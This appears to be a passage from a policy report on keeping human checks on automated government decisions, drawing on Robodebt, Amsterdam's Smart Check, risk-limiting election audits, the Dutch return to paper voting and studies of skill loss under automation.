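Officials may rarely use a power to override a system, as happened in Poland. From 2014, employment offices there used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result, but did so in only about 0.6% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015). The low rate does not prove that clerks were deferring to the software, since they may have agreed with it, but it gives no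 support to the idea that their power to change the result was a strong safeguard.

Experiments do not consistently find automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three studies in the Netherlands for *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second study, which did not use civil servants, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned. The civil servants did not show that pattern, but they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare-benefit fraud, which may have made them more careful.

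Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) tested a different safeguard, human oversight, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with a recommendation from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. These were private-sector tasks, but public bodies face the same difficulty, because someone who sees one application at a time may not notice a discriminatory pattern.

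Reviewers catch some errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-protection hotline see a score that estimates the risk to each child when they decide whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reported that Black and white children were selected for investigation at rates that differed by 9% with the workers' decisions, compared with 20% if the county had followed the algorithm alone.

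The hotline staff had advantages that the agency's three-minute reviewers lack. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history, so they could judge the case independently of the score. They also made such judgments every day. Human review is therefore worth paying for when the reviewer has separate information, enough time and practice at the underlying task. Reviewers still need to be able to report faults to someone who can repair the system, since the hotline staff's good judgment did not by itself correct the faulty scores.

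### Robodebt: years of questions without effect

Lawyers, tribunal members and the public all challenged Australia's Robodebt scheme, but it continued for more than four years. These critics had more knowledge and independence than most reviewers have.

The Department of Human Services paid benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy. Human Services had long checked the income people reported against tax records. Before 2015, its compliance officers investigated roughly 20,000 cases of differing figures a year themselves and could ask employers for payslips. The new scheme removed most of that work. By late 2016, Human Services was sending about 20,000 letters a week and leaving recipients to find the evidence, sometimes for jobs held as far back as 2010.

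The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that the system took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year and compared the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to show that they had not under-reported, and demanded repayment if they could not.

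Suppose a student earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, lost her job, and claimed benefit for the other 13. She correctly reported no earnings while on benefit. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight of her claim. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system would calculate a debt of 13 × A$500, or A$6,500, although she owed nothing. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so relying on averages without other evidence was unlawful as well as inaccurate.

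Government lawyers saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In June 2014, Human Services described the scheme's main features without identifying legislation as a barrier. In November, Social Services received legal advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ, a journal for the legal profession. LSJ also reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. The proposal that a cabinet committee approved on 25 March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal obstacle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a general manager at Human Services had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the proposal.

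Public criticism was widespread by the end of 2016, and in January 2017 Human Services paused the system. The department therefore had the practical power to stop it, but used the pause to work on recipients' experience of the process and left averaging in place.

Tribunal members were raising the more basic question of whether the debts were lawful. People who disputed a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed government decisions. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. Drawing on the Royal Commission's findings, The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases going back to 2016, the tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. (In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt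 Royal Commission*, the minister gives the number as 424.) Another 114 decisions accepted averaging, but the Royal Commission found that they had not considered the relevant legal provisions. The tribunal had rejected averaging in about four-fifths of these cases.

Each ruling helped one person. The department could have appealed, giving a higher tribunal or a court the chance to settle the question in public, or it could have accepted the reasoning and changed its policy. According to the minister's later account, the government did neither and behaved as if the decisions had not happened. The tribunal did not routinely publish first-instance social security decisions, so the next person to receive a demand was unlikely to know about Carney's reasoning.

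The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, might have made the connection. But he relied on the departments for information, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled him. According to the Royal Commission, officials met his staff in January 2017 and did not tell them about the 2014 advice. They later supplied that advice along with newer advice and a false explanation that the scheme had since changed. In April, a month after Carney's first decision, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law, which gave the department an official endorsement to use against its critics.

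Carney and his colleagues met some of the conditions for effective challenge, since they were competent and, as independent members, had no stake in the scheme. They had authority over individual debts but no influence over the rule that produced them. Officials inside government also had an incentive to stay silent, because the scheme was a budget measure and the money it was expected to recover counted as a saving. In 2018 even the head of Human Services raised concerns about the scheme's lawfulness with the department's chief counsel, but the scheme continued for another year.

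Litigation ended the practice of raising debts based solely on averaging. In 2019, people with debts took the government to the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and a court could bind the department in a way that the tribunal had not. In September, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the legislation. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator, dates the end of the practice to November 2019. That month, the court declared, with the government's consent, that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was invalid.

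Justice Murphy, who approved the settlement of a class action in 2021, put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.76 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. The settlement provided A$112 million in compensation, in addition to refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had revealed more about what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The harm was not only financial. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* recounts that Felicity de Somerville told reporters the agency took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017.

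Most of the proposals on internal challenge from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern what happens between a warning and a decision. The commission recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months, or record why they have not. It said they should have a system for bringing significant tribunal decisions to senior officials' attention, and that the new review body should publish important first-instance rulings. Under its proposals, managers would review and respond to feedback from front-line staff, and public servants would have a statutory duty to help the Ombudsman with an investigation. It also recommended that agencies make business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny.

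In its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the changes to the budget process and to dealings with the Ombudsman are now in place. It found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people referred to it and none by the other four. It did not refer the two for prosecution, because the admissible evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

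Robodebt also shows the danger of a narrow definition. Its central step divided a year's income by the number of fortnights. The 2011 banking guidance would probably have covered that step, because the calculation assumed steady earnings to produce an estimate. The 2026 version excludes simple arithmetic, so it might not cover the step.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, much earlier. Guo, Geiger and Braun describe the case in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The model was meant to select applications that deserved investigation for error or fraud. Caseworkers already made that selection, and the city hoped a model would do it more accurately and fairly.

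The developers chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims, and left out nationality, gender and age. The city spent about €500,000 on the project, plus about €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It tested the model for bias and consulted outside experts. It also consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of benefit recipients and their advocates, which opposed the project.

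Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The developers reweighted the cases in the training data, and the difference shrank. The city then ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications in 2023. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than the caseworkers at selecting cases. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the project.

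Deciding to stop Smart Check was easier than deciding to stop Robodebt would have been, for several reasons. The city had defined in advance what the model was supposed to improve, and it could compare the model's selections with those of its caseworkers. The results went to a politician who could end the project. No part of the welfare service depended on Smart Check, so applicants lost nothing when it stopped, and the city wrote off only a modest sum.

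The Participation Council's role is harder to assess. Its members objected to the idea of treating applicants as suspects, which better test results would not have resolved. The city heard the objection but went ahead with the pilot, and changed course when its own measurements showed that the model had not met the city's goals. If the pilot had gone well, the council could have voiced its objections but could not have stopped the system.

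## How can a system's results be checked without relying on the system?

Amsterdam could judge Smart Check because its caseworkers had been making the same selection themselves. An agency whose software has decided every claim for ten years has no such comparison unless it creates one. It needs independent evidence, meaning records or judgments from outside the system that staff can use to check its results. Vote counting is the best-developed example, although votes are hard to check because the ballot is secret and officials cannot ask people how they voted.

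### Software independence

Some voting machines keep votes only in electronic memory, so nobody can check afterwards whether the machine stored what the voter chose. If it didn't, a recount of the stored records will repeat the mistake.

Rivest and Wack (2006), in *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems*, named the property that these machines lack. A voting system is software-independent if an unnoticed software error cannot cause an undetectable change in an election result. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggests testing for this by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace all the software. If the adversary could then rig the election without risking detection, the system is not software-independent. The adversary also represents ordinary programming mistakes, since Rivest considers it effectively impossible to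 find them all on an election budget. He advises checking the results themselves: "verify the election results, not the voting system".

Paper ballots let people check an election result without relying on the software, because the voter marks the paper before any software reads it. If the scanner misreads the ballots, people can discover the error by counting them and correct the result without holding the election again. Rivest calls a system that allows such a correction strongly software-independent. In a weakly software-independent system, officials can detect the error but cannot recover the right result. A touch-screen machine can also print a paper record for the voter to check, but this works less well because some voters will not look at it.

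Rivest considers several substitutes for paper and finds them inadequate. Officials can test a machine during the election, but malicious code might detect the test and run correctly during it. They can confirm that the machine runs the certified software, but that software may contain the error. They can also run two vendors' systems side by side, but this would be difficult in practice and would probably leave them dependent on the software of both. The experiments on separately written programs also cast doubt on this last option, because the programs often failed on the same cases.

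A paper record of one step does not protect the others. Rivest gives the example of a polling station that uses paper ballots but keeps its list of who has voted only on a computer. Officials can recount the ballots, but they have to trust the list's software when they check that the number of ballots matches the number of people who voted.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Paper ballots make a check possible, but someone still has to carry it out. Counting every ballot by hand would work but is usually unnecessary. In a risk-limiting audit, officials examine a random sample of ballots and keep sampling until they either have strong evidence that the reported winner won or have counted every ballot by hand. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) explains the procedure for people without statistical training.

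Officials first secure the ballots. They must be able to show that nobody has added, removed or altered any, or the audit "might be mere theater". They also prepare a manifest, which lists every batch and the number of ballots in it, and compare its total with the reported results. Before anyone looks at a ballot, they agree on how to read unclear marks.

They then choose the risk limit, which is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong. With a limit of 5%, a wrong outcome has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full count. The 5% applies only when the reported outcome is wrong. The overall chance of a wrong final result is lower if most reported outcomes are right, because the audit cannot overturn a correct one.

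Officials then draw the sample. Observers need to see that every ballot has the same chance of selection, so officials might roll dice in public to produce a starting number for a published random-number program. The selection cannot be predicted before the roll, and anyone who knows the starting number can repeat the calculation afterwards.

In a comparison audit, people read each sampled ballot and compare it with the machine's record of that ballot. An error that made the winner's lead look larger than it was is called an overstatement. Missing a mark for the loser overstates the lead by one vote. Recording a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner overstates it by two, and a machine that works properly should almost never make this error.

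Officials stop the audit once the sample is large enough, given the errors found in it. Each error that overstated the winner's margin raises the required sample size, while an error that understated the margin lowers it by less. If overstatements keep appearing, officials eventually count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

### How many ballots are enough

When a comparison audit finds no discrepancies, the number of ballots it needs is approximately

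*n* ≈ 2*γ* ln(1/*α*) / *μ*

where *n* is the number of ballots in the sample, *α* is the risk limit and ln is the natural logarithm. *μ* is the diluted margin, the smallest reported lead in votes divided by the number of ballots cast. *γ* is a safety factor slightly above 1. The method comes from Stark (2010), in *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*.

Suppose a machine counts 100,000 ballots and reports 51,000 votes for one candidate and 49,000 for the other. The lead is 2,000 votes, so *μ* is 2%. If the machine switched votes and reported a winner who had not won, it must have switched at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total, because each switched ballot changes the lead by two votes. The chance that a random sample of *n* ballots contains none of the switched ballots is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls below 5% at 299 ballots. Errors that change the lead by less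 than two votes per ballot could also produce a wrong winner, but they would have to affect more ballots.

The safety factor *γ* adds a few more ballots to the sample. If *γ* were exactly 1, a single two-vote overstatement would force a full hand count, even if an auditor had just picked up the wrong ballot. With *γ* = 1.039 and *α* = 5%, the formula gives 2 × 1.039 × 2.996 / 0.02, or about 312 ballots. This is slightly cautious, since the exact rule in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* gives 310.

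The required sample depends on the percentage margin, not the number of votes cast, so 312 ballots would also be enough for a 2% lead among ten million votes. A closer contest needs a larger sample, about 3,100 ballots at a margin of 0.2%. With a 2% lead, Lindeman and Stark's rule also adds 70 ballots for each error that overstates the margin by one vote and 350 for each that overstates it by two.

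Much of the efficiency comes from comparing each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. Without those records, auditors can only look at the winner's share of the sampled votes. Lindeman and Stark expect that method to take 3,860 ballots when the winner has 52% of the vote and the risk limit is 10%. A comparison audit of the same contest would need about 120 if it found no errors.

Merced County, California, used a comparison audit in November 2011 even though its voting system could not report individual ballots. The county scanned all 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student wrote software to read the images. Officials posted his results online before ballots were drawn at random for the audit, so that anyone could check that the results stayed the same. The four people present each contributed two digits to the number that started the random draw. The auditors then compared 198 paper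 ballots with the student's results and found no differences, which confirmed the official winners at a 10% risk limit. Without this check against paper, agreement between the student's results and the official count would not have been enough.

### From Colorado to Georgia

When Lindeman and Stark wrote in 2012, no American state required risk-limiting audits, though a Colorado law was due to require them from 2014. Colorado and Rhode Island have written the audits into law, and election officials have also run them in California, Indiana, Ohio, Virginia and Denmark. Contests that cross county lines are harder to audit because counties have to coordinate their samples. If some counties' machines cannot produce a record of each ballot, all the counties may have to use a less efficient method.

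The number of ballots an audit must examine depends heavily on its design. Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards. Stark (2023) calculates that a newer method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. *Doing More With Less* (Ek, Blom and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler audit that checks only whether the machine's record of each ballot differs from the ballot itself, not how. It is easier to explain and works for more kinds of election, but it needs larger samples, sometimes much larger.

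Auditors also need to know how many ballots exist, since they cannot draw one that is missing from the list. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026) examines what happens when this number is uncertain. Officials can add empty rows to the machine's records and treat each as if it concealed a vote for the loser. This preserves the risk limit but makes the audit harder to finish. With standard settings, the audit can finish only if the uncertainty is less than a fifth of the margin, so a 2% margin requires knowing the number of ballots to within 0.4%.

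### The Dutch return to paper

The Netherlands had voting machines without a paper record and gave them up. By 2006, municipalities with about 98% of the electorate had introduced electronic voting, according to OSCE/ODIHR's *The Netherlands Parliamentary Elections 22 November 2006* (2007), a report by election observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Before that year's parliamentary election, a citizens' group called "We do not trust voting computers" showed that, in certain circumstances, people could intercept radiation from the machines and undermine the secrecy of the vote. The group also complained that the machines were poorly protected against manipulation. Amsterdam and some other municipalities returned to paper for the November election, and the share of voters using it rose from about 2% to 10%.

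The second of two government-appointed commissions, the Election Process Advisory Commission, published *Voting with confidence* on 27 September 2007. The commission preferred paper ballots because any voter can understand and observe the process, and officials can recount the ballots. But counting by hand had caused problems in practice, so it recommended a machine that prints a ballot for the voter to check and a separate electronic counter. It rejected voting devices that store the vote and also print a paper record, because officials would still rely on the software to store votes correctly.

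The withdrawal took less than a month. *Netherlands* (2013), by the National Democratic Institute (NDI), a US organisation that supports elections abroad, says that on the day the commission's report appeared, a government minister announced the end of the approval rules for voting machines. On 1 October, in a case that the citizens' group had brought in March, a district court removed the certification of all machines made by Nedap. The government had already withdrawn approval from the other supplier's machines, so municipalities had none they could lawfully use. Nedap's appeals failed. NDI's *Re-evaluation of the Use of Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* reports that within a year the government had decided on paper ballots and hand counting throughout the country. This decision went further than the commission had advised.

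Several circumstances made the return to paper voting easier. The Elections Act still regulated paper voting in detail, while the machines were regulated by secondary rules that the government could change more easily. Polling stations had kept their staff, more than 30,000 people on election day, so the country did not have to recruit a new workforce. Amsterdam had recently shown that a large city could run an election on paper. The next parliamentary election was not until June 2010, which left time to prepare.

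OSCE/ODIHR's *The Netherlands Early Parliamentary Elections 9 June 2010* (2010) found that the change had caused few significant problems, although some municipalities had objected to it. Observers saw minor counting difficulties, which they attributed to the large ballot paper, staff unfamiliar with hand counting, and training that varied between municipalities. They visited only a few polling stations, so they could have missed worse problems elsewhere. The size of the ballot paper is still an issue, and at least eleven municipalities planned to try a smaller one in the March 2026 local elections.

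A benefits agency could not count on returning to manual work so easily. Dutch polling staff have to do such work about once a year, for a day and an evening, while the agency's caseworkers would have to decide 1,900 claims every week.

### The same check in a benefits agency

The fictional agency can still borrow the audit. It has no winner to confirm, so it must decide what rate of wrong decisions it would want to know about. Suppose it chooses 2%. If a fraction *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no wrong decision is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the agency needs

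*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To check whether fewer than 2% of its decisions are wrong, an agency can have caseworkers redo a random sample of 149 cases. At 30 minutes each, this would take about 75 hours, less than a twentieth of a year's work for one full-time employee. If the caseworkers find no errors, the agency has good evidence that its error rate is below 2%, because with a higher rate, a sample of this size would contain no errors less than 5% of the time.

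Checking results independently first requires source documents that the agency keeps separate from the software's output. If the software reads a scanned payslip, stores only the income figure and deletes the scan, a caseworker who starts from that figure cannot tell whether the software misread the payslip. The agency should save applications and evidence as they arrive, in an archive that the decision software cannot change. It should also count the applications it receives separately from the software, because an application that the software lost will not appear in the list of decisions.

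Caseworkers must decide each sampled claim without seeing the software's decision, because a caseworker who sees "refused" at the top of a file may look for a reason to refuse. They should work out the payment from the documents and record it, and someone else can then compare it with the software's answer. They must also know the benefit rules from a source other than the software, and have practised them recently enough to apply them correctly. The agency should draw the sample only after the software's decisions are final, and should not let the supplier choose the cases.

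The agency also needs a rule, written before it draws the sample, for what to do after a bad result. Election law can treat the hand count as correct, but a caseworker may be wrong, so a senior colleague or lawyer should settle each difference between the caseworker and the software. If the software was wrong, the agency can look for the cause. It cannot redo everything, as an election office would, because that would take 50,000 hours. If the student-loan rule caused the error, for example, the agency can stop the software from deciding claims that involve student loans, search its files for the 1,000 or so affected each year, and have caseworkers decide those again in about 500 hours. If it finds no common cause, it should draw a larger sample. The written rule should also name the director who must act, since effective challenge requires a response as well as a finding.

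### Errors that a random sample misses

The student-loan error affects 1% of decisions, so a sample of 149 has about a 78% chance of including at least one affected decision. If the agency checked a new sample of this size every quarter, the chance of missing the error for a whole year would fall below 1%, provided the checkers know how the law treats loans. Rarer errors would require much larger samples.

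| Share of decisions that are wrong | Random cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Staff hours at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 30 |
| 2% | 149 | 75 |
| 1% | 299 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,498 |

An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 100 wrong decisions a year, and reliably finding even one of them would take nearly a full-time post. Complaints and appeals may be a cheaper way to find such rare errors, if claimants can tell that something is wrong.

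An overall error rate can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 500 of the agency's yearly claims come from seasonal workers, and the software gets 40% of these wrong, which is only 0.2% of all decisions. A random sample of 149 would have a 26% chance of including any of these errors, and a 47% chance of containing no seasonal workers' claims. A separate sample of 29 seasonal workers' claims would have a 95% chance of including an error even if only 10% of the group's decisions were wrong. Lindeman and Stark allow auditors to add targeted samples to the random one. But the agency has to suspect a group before it can sample it, and front-line staff and claimants' advisers may be best placed to suggest one.

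Some decisions have no agreed right answer. A ballot audit assumes that each ballot has a correct reading, and officials settle the rules for doubtful marks in advance. A benefits agency can set similar rules for income, but it may also have to decide whether two people live together as a couple, and experienced caseworkers can disagree about the same file. The agency can measure how often they disagree by having two caseworkers decide the same set of claims separately. If they differ on 8% of claims, and the software also differs from a caseworker on 8%, that is not evidence that the software is worse than the caseworkers. The disagreement may mean that the agency should write a clearer rule.

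Predictions are harder still to check. No document contains the grade a pupil would have earned in an exam that never took place. A tax office that ranks returns by risk can find out whether a return was wrong only if an inspector opens it, and inspectors open the ones ranked near the top. To learn what the ranking misses, the office would also have to give inspectors a random sample of low-ranked returns.

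## How quickly does the ability to do the work by hand fade, and how can it be kept?

Caseworkers can check the software's decisions, or take over from it, only while they can still decide a claim themselves. The best evidence on how that ability fades comes from other work, including industrial control rooms, an accounting firm, hospitals and airline cockpits. It doesn't show a single rate of decline. The accountants lost a complex skill over about seven years without noticing, and were still relearning it about two years after their software was gone.

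### What happens when practice stops

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens to the operators of an industrial plant when automatic controls take over work they used to do by hand. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the process, but leave them the tasks that the designers cannot automate. The designers also expect operators to monitor the automatic controls and take over when the controls fail.

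An experienced operator adjusts a process with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. This skill deteriorates without use, so an operator who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again when the automatic controls fail. By then the process is probably behaving strangely, so she needs more skill than usual to bring it under control.

Knowledge also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace that experience, because trainees who never practise understand and remember little of what they hear. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors could not be expected to have the same skills.

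A benefits caseworker has days to act, so slower reactions hardly matter to her, but the rest of the argument applies. Suppose the fictional agency's software decides the routine claims and passes on only those it cannot handle. The remaining caseworkers then see a few difficult claims and no ordinary ones to compare them with. New recruits don't learn the rules as their older colleagues did, by working through hundreds of simple claims. When those colleagues retire, the agency may still employ caseworkers, but none who has ever decided a full week's claims.

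Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator if that was impossible. Written procedures would not be enough, since they cannot cover every possibility and somebody has to fill the gaps. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene. On that reasoning, an agency whose software has run for eight years without a serious fault should spend more on practice than one whose software fails every month. Her paper explains why skills decline but does not estimate how fast.

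### The accounting firm that dropped its software

The closest organisational evidence comes from a firm that removed a system its accountants no longer understood. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) first reported the case, and *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gave a fuller account. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and kept accounts for other companies. The researchers went there to ask about automation in general, and discovered the loss of skill when three experienced accountants said they were struggling with work that software used to do.

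The work was fixed-asset accounting, which spreads the cost of things like buildings and machinery over the years they are used. In Finland, a company's accounts and its tax return can treat the same asset differently. Accountants have to track the differences from year to year, or the mismatch grows and becomes hard to trace.

According to the later account, specialised software did nearly all of this from 2008 to 2015. (According to the 2018 report, the firm used it for more than a decade.) Accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the figures, filled in a copy of the tax form and prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The accountants rarely opened the function that explained the software's calculations. The firm made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on to the others. Training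 was optional for everyone else, and managers did not test what anyone knew.

In 2015 the firm moved to a single general accounting system to simplify its technology. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to do the work in spreadsheets. The one accountant with up-to-date knowledge disliked the decision and left soon afterwards.

The others could no longer do the whole job, and some did not know what it included. When asked before the change which features they needed, they could not list everything the old software did. As a result, the firm thought a function that allocated depreciation differences was a luxury and left it out. Nobody did the allocation by hand either. Some months later, the tax agency and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures at all.

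The firm called in consultants from the old software's supplier, who traced the missing amounts and corrected the reports. The accountants opened old client files in the discontinued software and worked out its rules from its results. They copied the software's tax form into a spreadsheet, read the legislation and asked colleagues in other departments. Managers ran workshops on example cases, made outside training compulsory and had the accountants write manuals. By mid-2017 skills were clearly improving, though one accountant who had done mostly general bookkeeping was now spending most of her time on fixed assets.

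An agency that withdrew its software might find recovery harder than the accountants did. They could still open the old system and look at its past results, its supplier was willing to help, and at least one senior manager had kept her knowledge of the subject. A benefits agency in a dispute with its supplier could lose access to the software and the consultants on the same day.

### How reliance feeds itself

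Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss of skill with a diagram of feedback loops. Two of the loops are balancing, meaning that they reduce a problem, which in both cases is the burden of fixed-asset work. In one loop, accountants lighten the burden by paying close attention to the work and getting better at it, which takes a long time. In the other, they hand the work to software, which brings relief at once.

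The other two loops are reinforcing, so each turn strengthens the next. In the first, an accountant who relies on dependable software stops worrying about the work and pays less attention to it. Her skill declines, which makes the task harder to do unaided and gives her more reason to rely on the software. In the second, the software improves the firm's results, so managers see no reason to insist on training. Staff then pay even less attention to the work, and their skills decline further. While the software works, neither loop produces an error that would warn the firm.

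The researchers suggest looking for warning signs in three habits: knowing what the software is doing, keeping up with the subject and examining the results. In their case, when the head of the unit asked where a number in a tax report came from, an accountant answered that it came from the software's report. A director at the benefits agency could run a similar test by picking a payment and asking a caseworker to derive it from the applicant's documents and the legislation. If the caseworker points to the screen, staff may be losing the ability to do the work by hand, and the agency can find this out without switching the software off.

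The evidence is detailed but narrow. It comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, four of whom had experienced the loss themselves, and much of it is recollection. Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after the software's use. One of the accountants had never done fixed-asset work without the software, so she had never learned the skill. Some of the firm's trouble also came from having more manual work, which would have strained even accountants in full practice.

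### Measured losses in medicine

The most direct measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared this rate before and after four Polish centres introduced a system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

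The centres were in a trial that switched the system on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could study examinations without AI by doctors who used it on other days. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average. In the three months before the system arrived, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4%. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

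The doctors worked with and without AI on randomly chosen days, but the 6-point fall came from comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

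The study's results with AI switched on add to the doubt, because doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of those examinations, compared with 28.4% before the system arrived. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one would expect the assisted rate to hold up better. A different mix of patients or a busier schedule could have lowered both rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already slipped.

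Other research is inconclusive. A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the evidence inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no gain or loss of skill.

A benefits agency needs to know whether its caseworkers have lost a skill or only changed a habit. A caseworker who has only stopped reading files closely may recover within days of the agency switching off the software, but one who has forgotten how to calculate income from irregular work needs retraining. The agency can tell them apart by having caseworkers decide claims without the software for a week and comparing their accuracy on Monday and Friday.

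### Pilots and students

Airline pilots often fly by hand for only a few minutes of each flight. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) summarises several studies of how this affects their skills. In simulators, 38% to 44% of pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness, which means knowing where the aircraft is and what it is doing. Park and colleagues say the pilots kept their physical control of the aircraft better than this awareness, though one study they cite reports that automation erodes fine-motor flying skills too. America's aviation regulator has recommended more manual flying when the workload is low, much as Bainbridge proposed for plant operators.

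If mental skills do fade faster than physical ones, caseworkers are at greater risk of losing their skills than pilots, because their work is almost entirely mental. A drill that tests only whether staff can find and fill in the forms would miss the skills they are most likely to have lost.

In an experiment that Park and colleagues describe, students practised with GPT-4 for four 90-minute sessions and then scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had practised alone. A version that gave hints but no answers did not have this effect. The result is about learning rather than forgetting, so it applies more to an agency's recruits than to its veterans. A new caseworker who starts with the software's answer may never learn to decide claims without it, and the fallback depends on that skill. To avoid this, she could decide her first few hundred claims herself and see the software's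 decision only afterwards.

### A model of dependency

Park and colleagues use these studies to build a mathematical model of how people come to depend on AI. Let *H* be human capability and *D* the share of work that people delegate, both between 0 and 1. Capability changes over time according to

d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first part of the equation describes learning, which happens at rate *α*, only on the share of work that people still do themselves, and faster when they already know something. Because of the small number *ε*, people can relearn slowly from almost nothing. The second part describes forgetting, which happens at rate *β* on the share they delegate. In a second equation, delegation grows as long as the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds that of the people. This equation also includes social pressure to follow others.

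As the AI becomes more capable, people have more reason to delegate, so they practise less and fall further behind. When Park and colleagues simulated 100 people, average human capability stayed above 0.80 while *K* was below 0.80, but it was 0.59 at a *K* of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They call the steep drop near 0.85 a critical threshold. They also simulated requiring people to do some tasks without AI. At a *K* of 0.90, doing 20% of tasks unaided raised human capability from 0.159 to 0.305, which they describe as preserving 92% more of it.

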